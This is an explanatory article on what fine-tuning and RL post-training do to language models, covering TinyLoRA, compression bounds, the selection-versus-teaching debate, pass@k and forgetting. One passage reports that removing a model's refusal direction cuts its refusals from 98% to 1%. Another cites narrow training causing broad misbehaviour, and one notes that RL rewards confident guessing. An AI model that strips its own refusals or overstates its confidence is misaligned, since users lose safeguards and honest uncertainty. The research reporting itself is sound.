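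Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem, for example by adding "It was ___" after a film review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". With a meaningful prompt like this, the kernel often described the course of fine-tuning well, because a model that can already fill in blanks has to change only slightly. The kernel also helps explain the success of intrinsic dimension and LoRA. A random projection roughly preserves the overlaps between gradients, so training in a much smaller space can have nearly the same effect.

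The kernel view fails when the developer adds a new output layer with random weights, because the errors start large and the model has to change more. It also fails late in training with Adam, the usual optimiser, which adjusts the size of each step according to earlier gradients. Since it assumes that g(x) stays fixed, it can't describe training that substantially changes how the model represents its input. All 14 tasks had short answers, so the results may not apply to a chat model that learns to write whole pages.

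### TinyLoRA and 13 trained numbers

Later models can get by with even smaller updates. LoRA at its lowest rank still trains about 3 million numbers in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can train as few as one:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

As in LoRA, W is a frozen weight matrix. U, Σ and V come from its singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into separate directions ranked by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest r directions, and the main experiments used r = 2. Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. If all the weight matrices share a single v, the whole update has only one trainable number.

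The team used RL to train Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems with 7,500 for training. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Training 13 numbers raised the model's score on test problems from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take 208 bits, or 26 bytes. For an update of that size and 7,500 training problems, the formula for t gives about 0.10, so there is little room for memorisation.

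SFT did much worse than RL with such small updates, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. Suppose a worked solution in the SFT data has 150 tokens and the model's average loss is 0.5 nats per token. The solution contains about 108 bits that the model couldn't predict (150 × 0.5 / ln 2). Many of those bits concern arbitrary choices, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore". The SFT loss counts them just as much as the arithmetic, and a tiny update can't store all of this information.

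In RL, the only outside information is the reward. With four answers per problem and a reward of 0 or 1 for each, the reward provides at most four bits each time a problem is used. The answers also contain arbitrary wording, but it has no consistent relationship with the reward, so its effects tend to cancel out over many samples. The steps that lead to correct answers keep getting rewarded, so their effects add up.

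This is a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. The SFT solutions also came from outside the model, and the team notes that SFT might behave differently with on-policy data.

### How much did the 13 numbers add?

The 15-point gain looks less impressive next to a second table in the same paper, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers, a gain of only 3.6 points. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% baseline from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which lists an identical row of scores for the Qwen2.5-7B base model, so the "Instruct" label appears to be wrong.

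The real Instruct model does better still. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), by the model's developers, gives its GSM8K score as 91.6% with no extra training, about the same as the result with 13 numbers. The pattern is the same on harder problems. In the second table, training 13 numbers raises the score on MATH-500, a sample of 500 competition problems, from 64.6% to 74.6%. On MATH, the larger test from which MATH-500 is drawn, the developers report 75.5% for the Instruct model with no extra training.

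The low starting score of 76% probably comes from the test conditions. A maths score depends on the prompt, how the grading program finds the final answer, and how the model picks its tokens. As with Olmo 3's MMLU score, part of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, which shouldn't take much information.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) provide the best independent check in *How Low Can You Go*, with 2,098 training runs on ten models. They scored each model with *greedy decoding*, where the model always takes the most probable next token, and with *sampling*, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The table shows the effect of RL with TinyLoRA on the Qwen2.5-7B base model.

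| Trained numbers | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 86.7% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 88.5% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

Training sixteen numbers raised the sampled GSM8K score by 12.7 points but the greedy score by only 0.5. Even after training 256 numbers, both sampled scores were below the untrained model's greedy scores. So in this model, the training mostly made random sampling go wrong less often on problems where the most probable answer was already correct. But training four numbers raised the greedy GSM8K score by 7.9 points in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra pretraining on mathematics.

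With so few numbers to tune, the team could use Bayesian optimisation instead of gradients. This method tries a setting, records how many problems the model solves with it, and uses the results to choose the next setting. With four numbers, it raised the Qwen base model's sampled MATH-500 score by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for RL.

Other model families hardly improved when RL trained four numbers or fewer. Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points. At least two of them had plenty of room to improve. When Zeng and colleagues trained all the weights with RL on about 8,000 problems, Llama's GSM8K score rose from 39.7% to 79.2% and Mistral's from 21.2% to 75.0%. Some of the disagreement about tiny updates may come from tuning, because Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each update size and kept the best, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues set theirs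 by a fixed rule. But Morris and colleagues also found that Llama needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen to do equally well.

Qwen's pretraining is the most likely reason. According to Zeng and colleagues, it included a lot of synthetic data, and the base model could already follow instructions and check its own work. Morris and colleagues add that Qwen may have seen problems similar to those in GSM8K. If it saw the training problems themselves, the guarantee against memorisation also fails, because the formula holds only if the starting model was built without them. The number 13 therefore measures how close Qwen already was to doing well on this test, not how much information mathematical reasoning requires. A hospital shouldn't expect a 26-byte update to teach a model about discharge letters.

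### Guarantees for reinforcement learning

In July 2026 Zhu, Alur and Kang, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used the compression argument to derive a bound for a model with 4 billion parameters. A bound is *vacuous* if it guarantees only something trivial, such as an accuracy above zero. Theirs guarantees an accuracy on new problems above the untrained model's.

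RL complicates the argument because a model may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. Zhu and colleagues treated the random draws behind each answer as an extra input, so that the prompt and the draws together determine the answer. For a reward of 0 or 1, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

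C is the length of the update in bits, m is the number of training prompts, and n is the number of answers per prompt. Apart from small corrections, this formula is the same as the earlier one.

The formula's penalty depends only on the final update, not on how the developer found it. The team therefore trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA and RL, then used it to train a TinyLoRA student by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities provide a target for every token. The student had 3,984 trained numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the model. The team then rounded each number to one of five values. The last column below gives the theory's total deduction from measured accuracy at δ = 5%, including about 2 points because accuracy was measured on only a sample of the prompts.

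| Domain | Training prompts | Length of update | Subtracted from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 11 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 8 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6 points |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's, depending on the domain. This is good evidence that the students learned something general about each task.

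The distillation step also casts doubt on the idea that small updates need a sparse signal. A target for every token contains far more information than one reward per answer, yet students trained this way earned about 10% more reward than those trained directly with RL on the same small set of numbers. The difference between SFT and RL at 13 numbers may depend more on who wrote the training text than on how many bits it contained. (The students had about 300 times as many trained numbers, so the comparison isn't exact.) In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rank-32 LoRA learned to match the probabilities of an RL-trained teacher on just 100 random problems. It reproduced the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 for all four pairs of models. The LoRA had 0.27% to 0.49% as many numbers as the base model, or around 20 million or more for a 7-billion-parameter model. That is more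 than enough to memorise 100 problems, but the LoRA still did well on new ones.

No existing bound explains a result like that. With 500 prompts instead of 456,285, the formula would subtract about 2.6 from the mathematics student's accuracy, which is at most 1, so it would guarantee nothing. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points with 500 examples, the simpler formula for t would allow an update of only about ten bits. Compression explains why simpler updates are less likely to overfit, but the evidence that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples works is still mainly experimental.

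For someone with a small dataset, testing on held-out examples gives a much better guarantee. If a hospital keeps 500 discharge letters out of training and tests the finished model on them, it can be 95% confident that the model's true accuracy is at most about 5.5 points below the measured figure, however large the update was. Both kinds of guarantee cover only new examples like those in the sample. A model can pass such a test even if training has changed how it answers questions on other subjects or which requests it refuses.

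## Does a small dataset teach new behaviour or select existing behaviour?

An update as small as TinyLoRA's 26 bytes cannot store much mathematics, so it must work mainly by changing how the model uses what it learned in pretraining. Many researchers think most small fine-tuning datasets work the same way. They think the examples *elicit* behaviour, making the model reliably do something it could already do some of the time, rather than teach it something it could not do before. The difference matters because a few hundred examples may be enough to elicit an existing behaviour but far too few to teach a new one.

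### A base model as many writers

Pretraining text comes from novelists, lawyers, forum users and people who write software manuals, and a model that predicts all of it well has to imitate all of them. *PICLe* (2024), a paper on steering a model's personality, treats the model as a weighted mixture. In simplified form:

P(text) = α₁P₁(text) + α₂P₂(text) + …

Each P describes how one type of writer continues a text, and each α is that type's weight. A prompt shifts these weights for one conversation. After "Dear Sir or Madam", for example, writers of formal letters become much more likely. The selection account holds that fine-tuning shifts these weights permanently. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a strict version in which each training example counts as evidence about who is writing.

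Bayes's rule shows how fast such evidence could add up. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. Suppose a base model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on a writer who drafts discharge letters just as a hospital wants them, and each training letter is 1.05 times likelier under that writer than under the others. After n letters,

odds = (1/1,000) × 1.05ⁿ

| Training examples | Odds | Probability of this writer |
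|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 142 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 200 | 17 | 95% |

No single letter is strong evidence, but the small advantages multiply. A writer 100 times rarer would need only about 94 more letters to catch up. A writer with a weight of zero stays at zero after any number of letters, so training would have to teach that writer's behaviour rather than select it.

### Where the analogy breaks down

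The Bayesian description of fine-tuning is an analogy, because a base model contains no list of writers and gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes's rule. The description fits prompting better. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) reviews experiments in which trained transformers maintain something like Bayesian odds as they process text.

Suppose training could change only the writers' weights, and a softmax turned the writers' scores into probabilities. Plain gradient descent would then move in the same direction as Bayes's rule, but at a different pace. Each step would change a writer's score in proportion to how far one example shifts that writer's probability under Bayes's rule. In the illustration, that shift is about 0.00005 at the start and 0.012 once the probability reaches one half, whereas Bayes's rule adds the same amount to the log odds every time. Bayes's rule also counts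 each letter once, but developers often train on a small dataset many times, and the result depends on the learning rate and the number of passes.

More importantly, real training changes weights that all the writers share, so it can alter the writers, damage some of them, or build an ability none of them had. For instance, a model can learn a company's private format for calling software tools that never appeared in the pretraining text.

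Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call the strict version "somewhat too strong", and their own tests give evidence for and against it. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the line as part of a programming notebook file, much as a base model might. So imitation of other writers seems to survive post-training. In another test, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a very harmful one, and the model had to predict how the coin landed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the harmless outcome a probability of 88% and the harmful one 1%, while its base model typically gave them near-even odds across many versions of the test. Post-training had therefore changed how the model predicted the user's text, which a simple change in the assistant's character doesn't explain.

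### Style from a thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version of the selection account, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, the team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the rest.

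Crowd workers then compared the model with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time and those of Google's Bard 58% of the time. It also beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. Adding just 30 dialogues to the training data made it much better at long conversations.

Human preference tests format and tone well but capability poorly, and the hypothesis covers both. The safety results were also mixed. The dataset contained 13 prompts with some harmful element, most of them answered with a full or partial refusal. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent.

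If the assistant's style is already in the base model, a prompt should be enough to bring it out. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this with a 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions and three examples written in a typical assistant's style. With this prompt, the Mistral 7B base model scored 4.63 out of 5, while Mistral's own fine-tuned version scored 4.44. GPT-4 did most of the judging. The weaker Llama 2 7B scored 4.33 with the prompt and 2.90 without examples, while its fine-tuned version scored 4.47. A prompt changes no weights, so this is strong evidence that the style was already in the base model. Lin and colleagues still thought that coding, mathematics and agents might need fine-tuning.

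They also compared the two Llama models token by token, checking what the base model would have written next at each position in the fine-tuned model's answers. The base model's top choice matched the fine-tuned model's token 77.7% of the time, and that token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

These percentages somewhat overstate the support for the selection account, because the base model was always given the fine-tuned model's answer so far. One changed word can also determine the rest of the answer, as "cannot" does at the start of a refusal. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a case where the opening words "To find" moved a base model towards a step-by-step answer, a format that produces correct answers more consistently. Style and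 skill are therefore harder to separate than the hypothesis implies.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, evaluated models on standard benchmarks instead of by human preferences. The models' reasoning kept improving significantly with more fine-tuning examples, and suitable post-training made them much better at using new knowledge to answer multi-step questions. The researchers called the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

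*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* attributes much of this dispute to vague terms. Some supporters point to small datasets, others to small updates or to prompting, while critics assume that an ability already present should need very few examples to reach its limit. The paper instead measures how much information it takes to reach a given score using the base model. This makes the claim easier to test but also weaker, because pretraining can reduce the information needed to add a skill without having already supplied that skill.

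### Small reasoning datasets

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from style to competition mathematics by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long worked solutions.

| | s1 | LIMO |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 817 |
| AIME 2024, before and after | 26.7% → 50.0% | 16.5% → 57.1% |
| MATH-500, before and after | 84.0% → 92.6% | 79.4% → 94.8% |

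The "before" scores belong to the same model, so the ten-point difference on AIME comes from test conditions. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

Still, the gains are large, and two details suggest that the examples taught little mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues' grading program marked only 53.6% of their training solutions as correct. A wrong solution can still show a model how to work at length, check a step and start again, even though it can't teach the right answer. Ye and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on their 817 examples. It has the same size and design but weaker pretraining in mathematics and code, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500.

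Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning "just activates" an ability from pretraining. But their starting model had already been through full post-training, so it was not a base model, and the new solutions it was trained on came largely from stronger reasoning models. The small datasets were also heavily selected. Ye and colleagues filtered tens of millions of problems to get their 817, and the 1,000 s1 examples came from a pool of 59,000. Training on a random 1,000 from that pool gave an AIME score of only 36.7%. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, barely above the score for the selected 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −13 to +20 points. A small, well-chosen set works, but AIME has too few questions to show that the other 58,000 examples were useless.

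### One example, or random rewards

RL can work with even less data. In 2025 Yiping Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. They attributed all but 8.6 points of the gain to better formatting.

In the same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever improved must already have been in the model. But Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025.

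A random reward favours no answer on average, so researchers disagree about how it could help. One explanation is *clipping*, a limit on how far each update can change a token's probability. The limit may favour tokens that were already likely, which for Qwen include the tokens it uses to reason in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how randomly the model chooses tokens. Less randomness would help for the same reason that greedy decoding beat sampling in the tests by Kulkarni and colleagues.

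Memorisation could also explain Qwen's gains from random rewards. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and again found gains for Qwen but not for Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a small gain on LiveMathBench, where the model showed no such sign of memorisation. That gain seems to come from formatting, since the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Recalling test answers is also existing behaviour, but it doesn't help someone with new questions.

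Memorised tests probably don't explain every gain from faulty rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the maths questions used in training with strings of random tokens and set the rewards by coin toss. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, an OLMo 2 model's accuracy on test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The instruction alone seems to have prompted useful habits, which a lucky run of coin tosses then reinforced.

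### Pass@k

Researchers need a way to find out what a model could already do before training. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. A large k reveals abilities that an ordinary score is too low to show. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@256 of about 92%.

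*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models generally caught up and then overtook them. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5-7B base model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems.

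| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL quadrupled the model's chance of solving a training problem at the first attempt, but the trained model solved slightly fewer of those problems over repeated attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while an RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. One exception is MATH-500, where the model trained for 150 RL steps still solved more problems than the base model when each had 256 attempts per problem (97.2% against 96.2%).

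Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the correct one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

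Later work has found the same effect in newer models. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding before RL but solved afterwards. Before RL, the model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

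By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat the original at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tested. This makes s1 and LIMO weaker evidence for selection, because they also used stronger models' solutions. Some of their gains may come from new behaviour learned from those solutions, and neither project used pass@k to check.

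### When longer RL adds skill

It is hard to teach a model anything new with RL, because a problem that the model never solves provides no training signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that most need new reasoning. It proposes using a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, to address this.

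Longer training may help as well. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and the gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. In the study of the 29 GSM8K problems, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with a grader that ignored formatting.

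*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RL on a trillion-parameter model. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. The early rise contradicts the claim that RL only narrows the range of problems a model can solve. But the paper attributes that rise to reasoning patterns already dormant in the pretrained model, so it counts even this as a kind of elicitation.

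*KARL* (2026) reports bigger gains for agents that search for information over many steps. After three rounds of RL, the model's best result from two attempts was better than the starting model's best from sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to show whether RL taught new behaviour or selected existing behaviour, because in Yue and colleagues' tests the base model often needed a hundred or more to catch up with the trained one.

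*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build long solutions absent from the base model by improving steps it can already do. Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, it will succeed about once in 24. Training only made existing abilities more reliable, but the model can now complete a task that it couldn't in practice before. Much of the dispute is about whether to call that a new skill.

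### Which account fits which behaviour

Selection explains very well how a small dataset changes a model's format, tone and length, and how it gets the model to answer a question instead of continuing it. A prompt alone can produce all of these changes in a strong base model. Selection also explains much of the gain from small reasoning datasets and short RL runs, if pretraining covered the subject heavily. It only partly explains refusals, which a few examples or a prompt can bring out, but not always reliably.

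Training is better described as teaching new behaviour when the starting model fails no matter how many attempts it gets, or when success depends on a long chain of steps. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. They also cite one in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, so post-training can add skills but doesn't always do so. They expect the claim that post-training mostly elicits existing abilities to become less true as companies spend more on it.

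A hospital can check which case it is in before collecting much data. It can put three good discharge letters in a model's prompt, generate 50 more for new patients, and have a doctor mark them. If several are good, a few hundred examples will probably make the model write good letters reliably. If none are good, the model's success rate with that prompt is probably below 6%, and the hospital may need far more data or a different base model.

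Selection is imprecise even when it works. Training on the examples makes the model more likely to imitate every kind of writer who might have produced them, including writers with unwanted traits. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour.

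## What does post-training do to knowledge the base model already has?

If small datasets mostly select from what a model can already do, post-training should leave most of its knowledge in place. Yet fine-tuned models sometimes fail questions they used to answer correctly. Suppose a base model can complete a sentence with the right dose of a drug, but gets the dose wrong after a hospital fine-tunes it on discharge letters. Training may have *erased* the fact, so that nothing in the weights would produce it, or *hidden* it, so that it is still in the weights but the model no longer uses it when asked in the ordinary way. Post-training can also make a fact *easier to reach*. A base model might give the dose only after several examples in the prompt, while the tuned model gives it without any.

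A model can give the same wrong answer whether post-training erased a fact or only hid it. To tell which happened, researchers change the prompt, retrain the model briefly to see how fast the correct answer comes back, or examine the activity inside the network.

### Looking inside the model

In 2023 Samyak Jain and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks, such as counting how often a letter appears in a string, so they knew exactly which abilities each model had. They then fine-tuned the models on related tasks and checked whether the old abilities were still there. Fine-tuning rarely removed them. More often, the model had learned a thin "wrapper" that changed whether the old ability affected the output. Pruning a few parts of the network or training it for a few more steps could bring the ability back.

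Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2024) found a case of improved access in Llama 7B. Their prompts listed the contents of several boxes, and the model had to identify what was in one of them. They traced the answer to a *circuit*, a small set of components that work together. Versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic did better at the box task using largely the same circuit. Copying the circuit's activity from a tuned model into the original also improved the original's answers. Fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism, at least for this narrow task.

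Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, made a broader comparison, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To find where a model keeps a fact, they used pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France":

1. Run the model on the true statement and save its internal activity at every layer and word.
2. Run it on the false statement, but replace the activity at one layer and word with the saved version.
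3. Check how far the model's verdict moves from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". A large move means that this place carries the relevant knowledge.

Repeating this everywhere gives a map of the model. The maps for Llama's base and Instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Activity copied from the base model almost always worked in the tuned one, but copying in the other direction often failed. The tuned model had apparently kept the old representations and added new ones. But statements about well-known cities are an easy test, so the result is weak evidence about rare facts, which a model is more likely to lose.

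Du and colleagues also compared how the models represent truth and refusal. They subtracted a model's average activity on false statements from its average on true ones, which gives a *direction* that separates the two. When applied to the Instruct model, the base model's truth direction classified statements about as well as the Instruct model's own, differing by less than 4 percentage points on each of six test sets.

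The refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, had changed much more. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's only cut it to 95%. Post-training had therefore created a largely new mechanism for refusing, while reusing the old one for telling true from false. This may help explain why further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the model retains its factual knowledge.

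### Calibration

Post-training also changes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is *calibrated* if it is right 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

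*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, with the tuned models answering in their usual chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6 → 16.7 |
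| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3 → 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2 → 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3 → 24.5 |

Every tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. Expected calibration error rose by 15.8 points on average, and the chat format caused only 2.7 of those points. The models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own rather than the user's, depending on how the researchers asked for their confidence. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore gave better confidence estimates.

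*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that minimising next-token loss makes base models calibrated, even though nobody trains them for it. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce its loss by about 0.02 per question. If the model can easily learn this correction, pretraining will probably have made it already. The theory predicts good calibration for short answers and poor calibration after step-by-step reasoning, because the model can't predict in advance which answer its reasoning will reach. Tests on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters supported these predictions.

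RL removes this pressure. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, a model whose most likely answer is right 60% of the time gets the highest expected reward by always giving that answer, so training pushes its probability towards 100%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that common benchmarks have the same flaw. They score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining.

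The tuned model still seems to have much of the lost information. In *BaseCal* (2026), Tan, Yang and colleagues had the base model score the tuned model's answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this reduced the ECE from 17.3 points to 3.1. They then used a linear map from the tuned model's final layer to the base model's, which avoided running the base model each time and gave an ECE of 3.9. A linear map can't create information, so the tuned model's activity must still have contained most of what it needed to judge its answers. On harder question sets the error stayed high, at 25 points for one and 31 for another.

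More training can also restore calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT brought the average ECE of Qwen3-4B, whose original training ended with RL, to 3.4 points. The SFT data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. Ordinary domain data contains no such questions, so a hospital should check a fine-tuned model's probabilities before treating them as chances of being right.

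### Measuring forgetting

*Forgetting* usually means a fall in test scores on old tasks after training on a new one. Comparing averages can hide a lot of it, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, instead count the individual questions that change from right to wrong. They then subtract the share that would change through lucky guesses alone:

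chance changes = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Here k is the number of options per question. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of questions changing from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 2 of those 15 percentage points (0.2/3 × 0.3), so the model has forgotten 13% of the questions, although its accuracy fell by only 10 points.

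One study compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after post-training and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Forgetting was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics often improved a lot. Earlier experiments had found more severe forgetting, but many of them trained a model on a sequence of narrow tasks, which isn't how companies normally build assistants. The study's measure can't distinguish facts a model has lost from facts it still has but doesn't present clearly. Some programming models, for example, answered "Who was the president of the US?" and then continued into computer code, which made the answer hard to extract.

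How much a model forgets also depends on how much training can change it. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, using either about 100,000 instruction examples or up to about 20 billion tokens of text. LoRA preserved more of the model's performance on common-sense and science questions than full fine-tuning did, but at its usual low ranks it learned less of the new domain. Full fine-tuning changed the weights with a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA. A low-rank update that is sufficient for a small task can therefore be too limited for a whole domain, and LoRA retains more of the model's earlier abilities partly because it learns less of the new domain.

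### Knowledge that only seems lost

The clearest case of hidden knowledge comes from image recognition. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues took a classifier that had learned to recognize 1,000 kinds of object from photographs and fine-tuned it on sketches of half of them. Its accuracy on sketches of the other half fell from 23% to 3%, so it seemed to have forgotten those 500 kinds.

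But when the researchers classified images using only the network's internal features, accuracy on the missing half of the classes had gone up. The model could still tell the missing objects apart, and it had become better at recognising sketches in general. The damage was in the final scores, where training had raised the 500 classes it included so far that the model nearly always chose one of them. Adding the same constant to the scores of all the missing classes restored their accuracy.

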